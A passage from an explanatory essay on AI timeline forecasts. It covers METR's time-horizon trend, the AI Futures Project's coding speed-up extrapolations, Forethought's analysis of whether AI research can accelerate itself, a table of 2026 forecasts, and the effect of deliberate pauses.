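The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, includes a similar factor in its forecasts, but its factor sets how much additional effective compute each doubling of the horizon requires, rather than how much time. A good argument for letting doublings become easier is that AI that can do everything people do could complete tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such AI arrives, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

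The argument leaves open when this begins and how strong it is. METR calls the model "highly sensitive" to the factor and says there is little data for choosing its value. Changing the factor can move the arrival of an "automated coder" from 2028 to 2050. An automated coder is AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A reader who set the factor so that the horizon grew exponentially with effective compute got a date of 2042.

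The measurements so far can't establish whether the doubling time is shrinking. The horizon doubled 6.5 times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. If each doubling had taken 95% as long as the one before, the doubling time would have fallen by about a quarter over that period. METR's confidence interval for the average doubling time since 2023 is consistent with a fall of that size and with no change. The difference matters because, in the table, growth has an end date at 95% but not at 100%.

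The forecasters have since reduced their reliance on the horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If this speed-up is now u, an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of U, and the excess over 1 doubles every d months, the waiting time is

d · log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required speed-up of 20. The formula then gives 21 months from August 2026, or about May 2028.

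The present speed-up is uncertain, though. Anthropic's employees reported a median of 1.25 for heavy users of its coding tool in September 2025, and an average of 4 the following spring. The two surveys covered different groups, and programmers have overestimated their gains before. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks people who expected to gain from AI were less willing to take part. With 1.04 in the formula, the automated coder arrives in spring 2030. This large disagreement about the present changes the forecast by only two years, whereas the factor for the time horizon could change it by more than twenty.

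The AI Futures Project also extrapolated AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. This made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But he chose the parameters for each method himself, and the group acknowledges that existing views may have influenced such choices, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

### Whether AI research can speed itself up

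Runaway growth requires AI to improve AI faster than further improvements become harder to find. A growing speed-up for human programmers does not yet meet that condition. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips write research papers. At first, one AI writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs.

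If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If those two doublings need 3 and 4.5 papers instead, they take 1.5 and 1.1 months, and the formula reaches infinity eight months after the start. Progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the last.

Outside the toy model, Forethought expresses this with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles once. Once AI does all the research, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so growth accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. Researchers can estimate r before that point by comparing past progress with the number of people who produced it. For image recognition from 2012 to 2022, Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.4. If the first doubling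 took a month, the end date would then be 5.6 months after that doubling began. But the 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4, and at 0.8 each doubling would take 19% longer than the last. The central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

These estimates probably favour acceleration too much. While researchers were improving image recognition, their compute for experiments was also growing fast, so some of the progress attributed to them may have come from compute. In Forethought's scenario the number of chips stays fixed, which Forethought names as one of two main obstacles to acceleration. The other is that training a new model can take months. More efficient software could shorten experiments and training runs, so neither obstacle rules out acceleration. In August the AI Futures Project began to simulate the training of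 each new model explicitly, and found very fast acceleration less likely as a result.

The evidence that AI is speeding up its own development grew stronger in 2026. Amodei's estimate of the speed-up rose from about 5% in mid-2025 to 15–20% in February. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert METR's November findings about Anthropic to a 1.7-fold speed-up, or 70%. If these figures are comparable, the percentage speed-up doubled roughly every three to five months.

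The 2026 figures, however, come from different people using different methods, and even a real 1.7-fold speed-up doesn't show that r is above 1, because humans still do much of the work. The remaining tasks may also limit progress. If AI did its share instantly, automating half the work would double the speed, but a twentyfold speed-up would require automating 95%. The figures are good evidence that feedback has begun at one company and much weaker evidence that it will run away.

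### What current forecasts predict

Forecasts that appear to disagree about when "AGI" will arrive are often about different events. On Metaculus in July 2026, the median date was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median date was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Their median probability that it will was 80%, which implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

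The AI Futures Project's forecasts concern research inside AI companies and have changed several times. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. According to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo then moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland brought his forward by a similar amount, to 2030.

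| Forecaster | Date of forecast | End point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | February 2026 | "Country of geniuses" | About 50% within one to three years |
| METR (Kwa) | February 2026 | 99% of AI research automated | Median 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
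| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

The November forecast is the earliest, although its end point, a superhuman AI researcher, is more demanding than an automated coder. That end point is reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecast moved earlier mainly because of METR's report about Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made errors. The November forecast is the most recent of these, but it depends heavily on one estimate whose basis is mostly private.

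The forecasts of an automated coder in 2028 and the experts' AGI in 2050 could both be right, because AI might take over programming and then need two more decades to match good lawyers, managers and teachers. The AI Futures Project considers such a gap unlikely because it expects automated research to speed up everything that follows. Halstead thinks that once AI also improves chips and their production, a gap of more than five years between an automated coder and AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would be quite unlikely. Much of the difference between 2028 and 2050 comes from the definitions, and much of the rest comes from disagreement over whether AI research will accelerate itself.

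The early dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Since August, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, and the November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. That condition did not fully hold in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

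A two-week pause lasts about a tenth of METR's 131-day doubling time, and rivals can keep training during it, so pauses on this scale hardly change a forecast. A long pause by all the leading companies would change it much more. Forethought suggests that people might slow AI development whenever it seems too fast and let it speed up when it seems too slow, as governments tightened and loosened Covid lockdowns. Growth that would otherwise have become faster than exponential could then stay close to exponential for as long as these controls worked.
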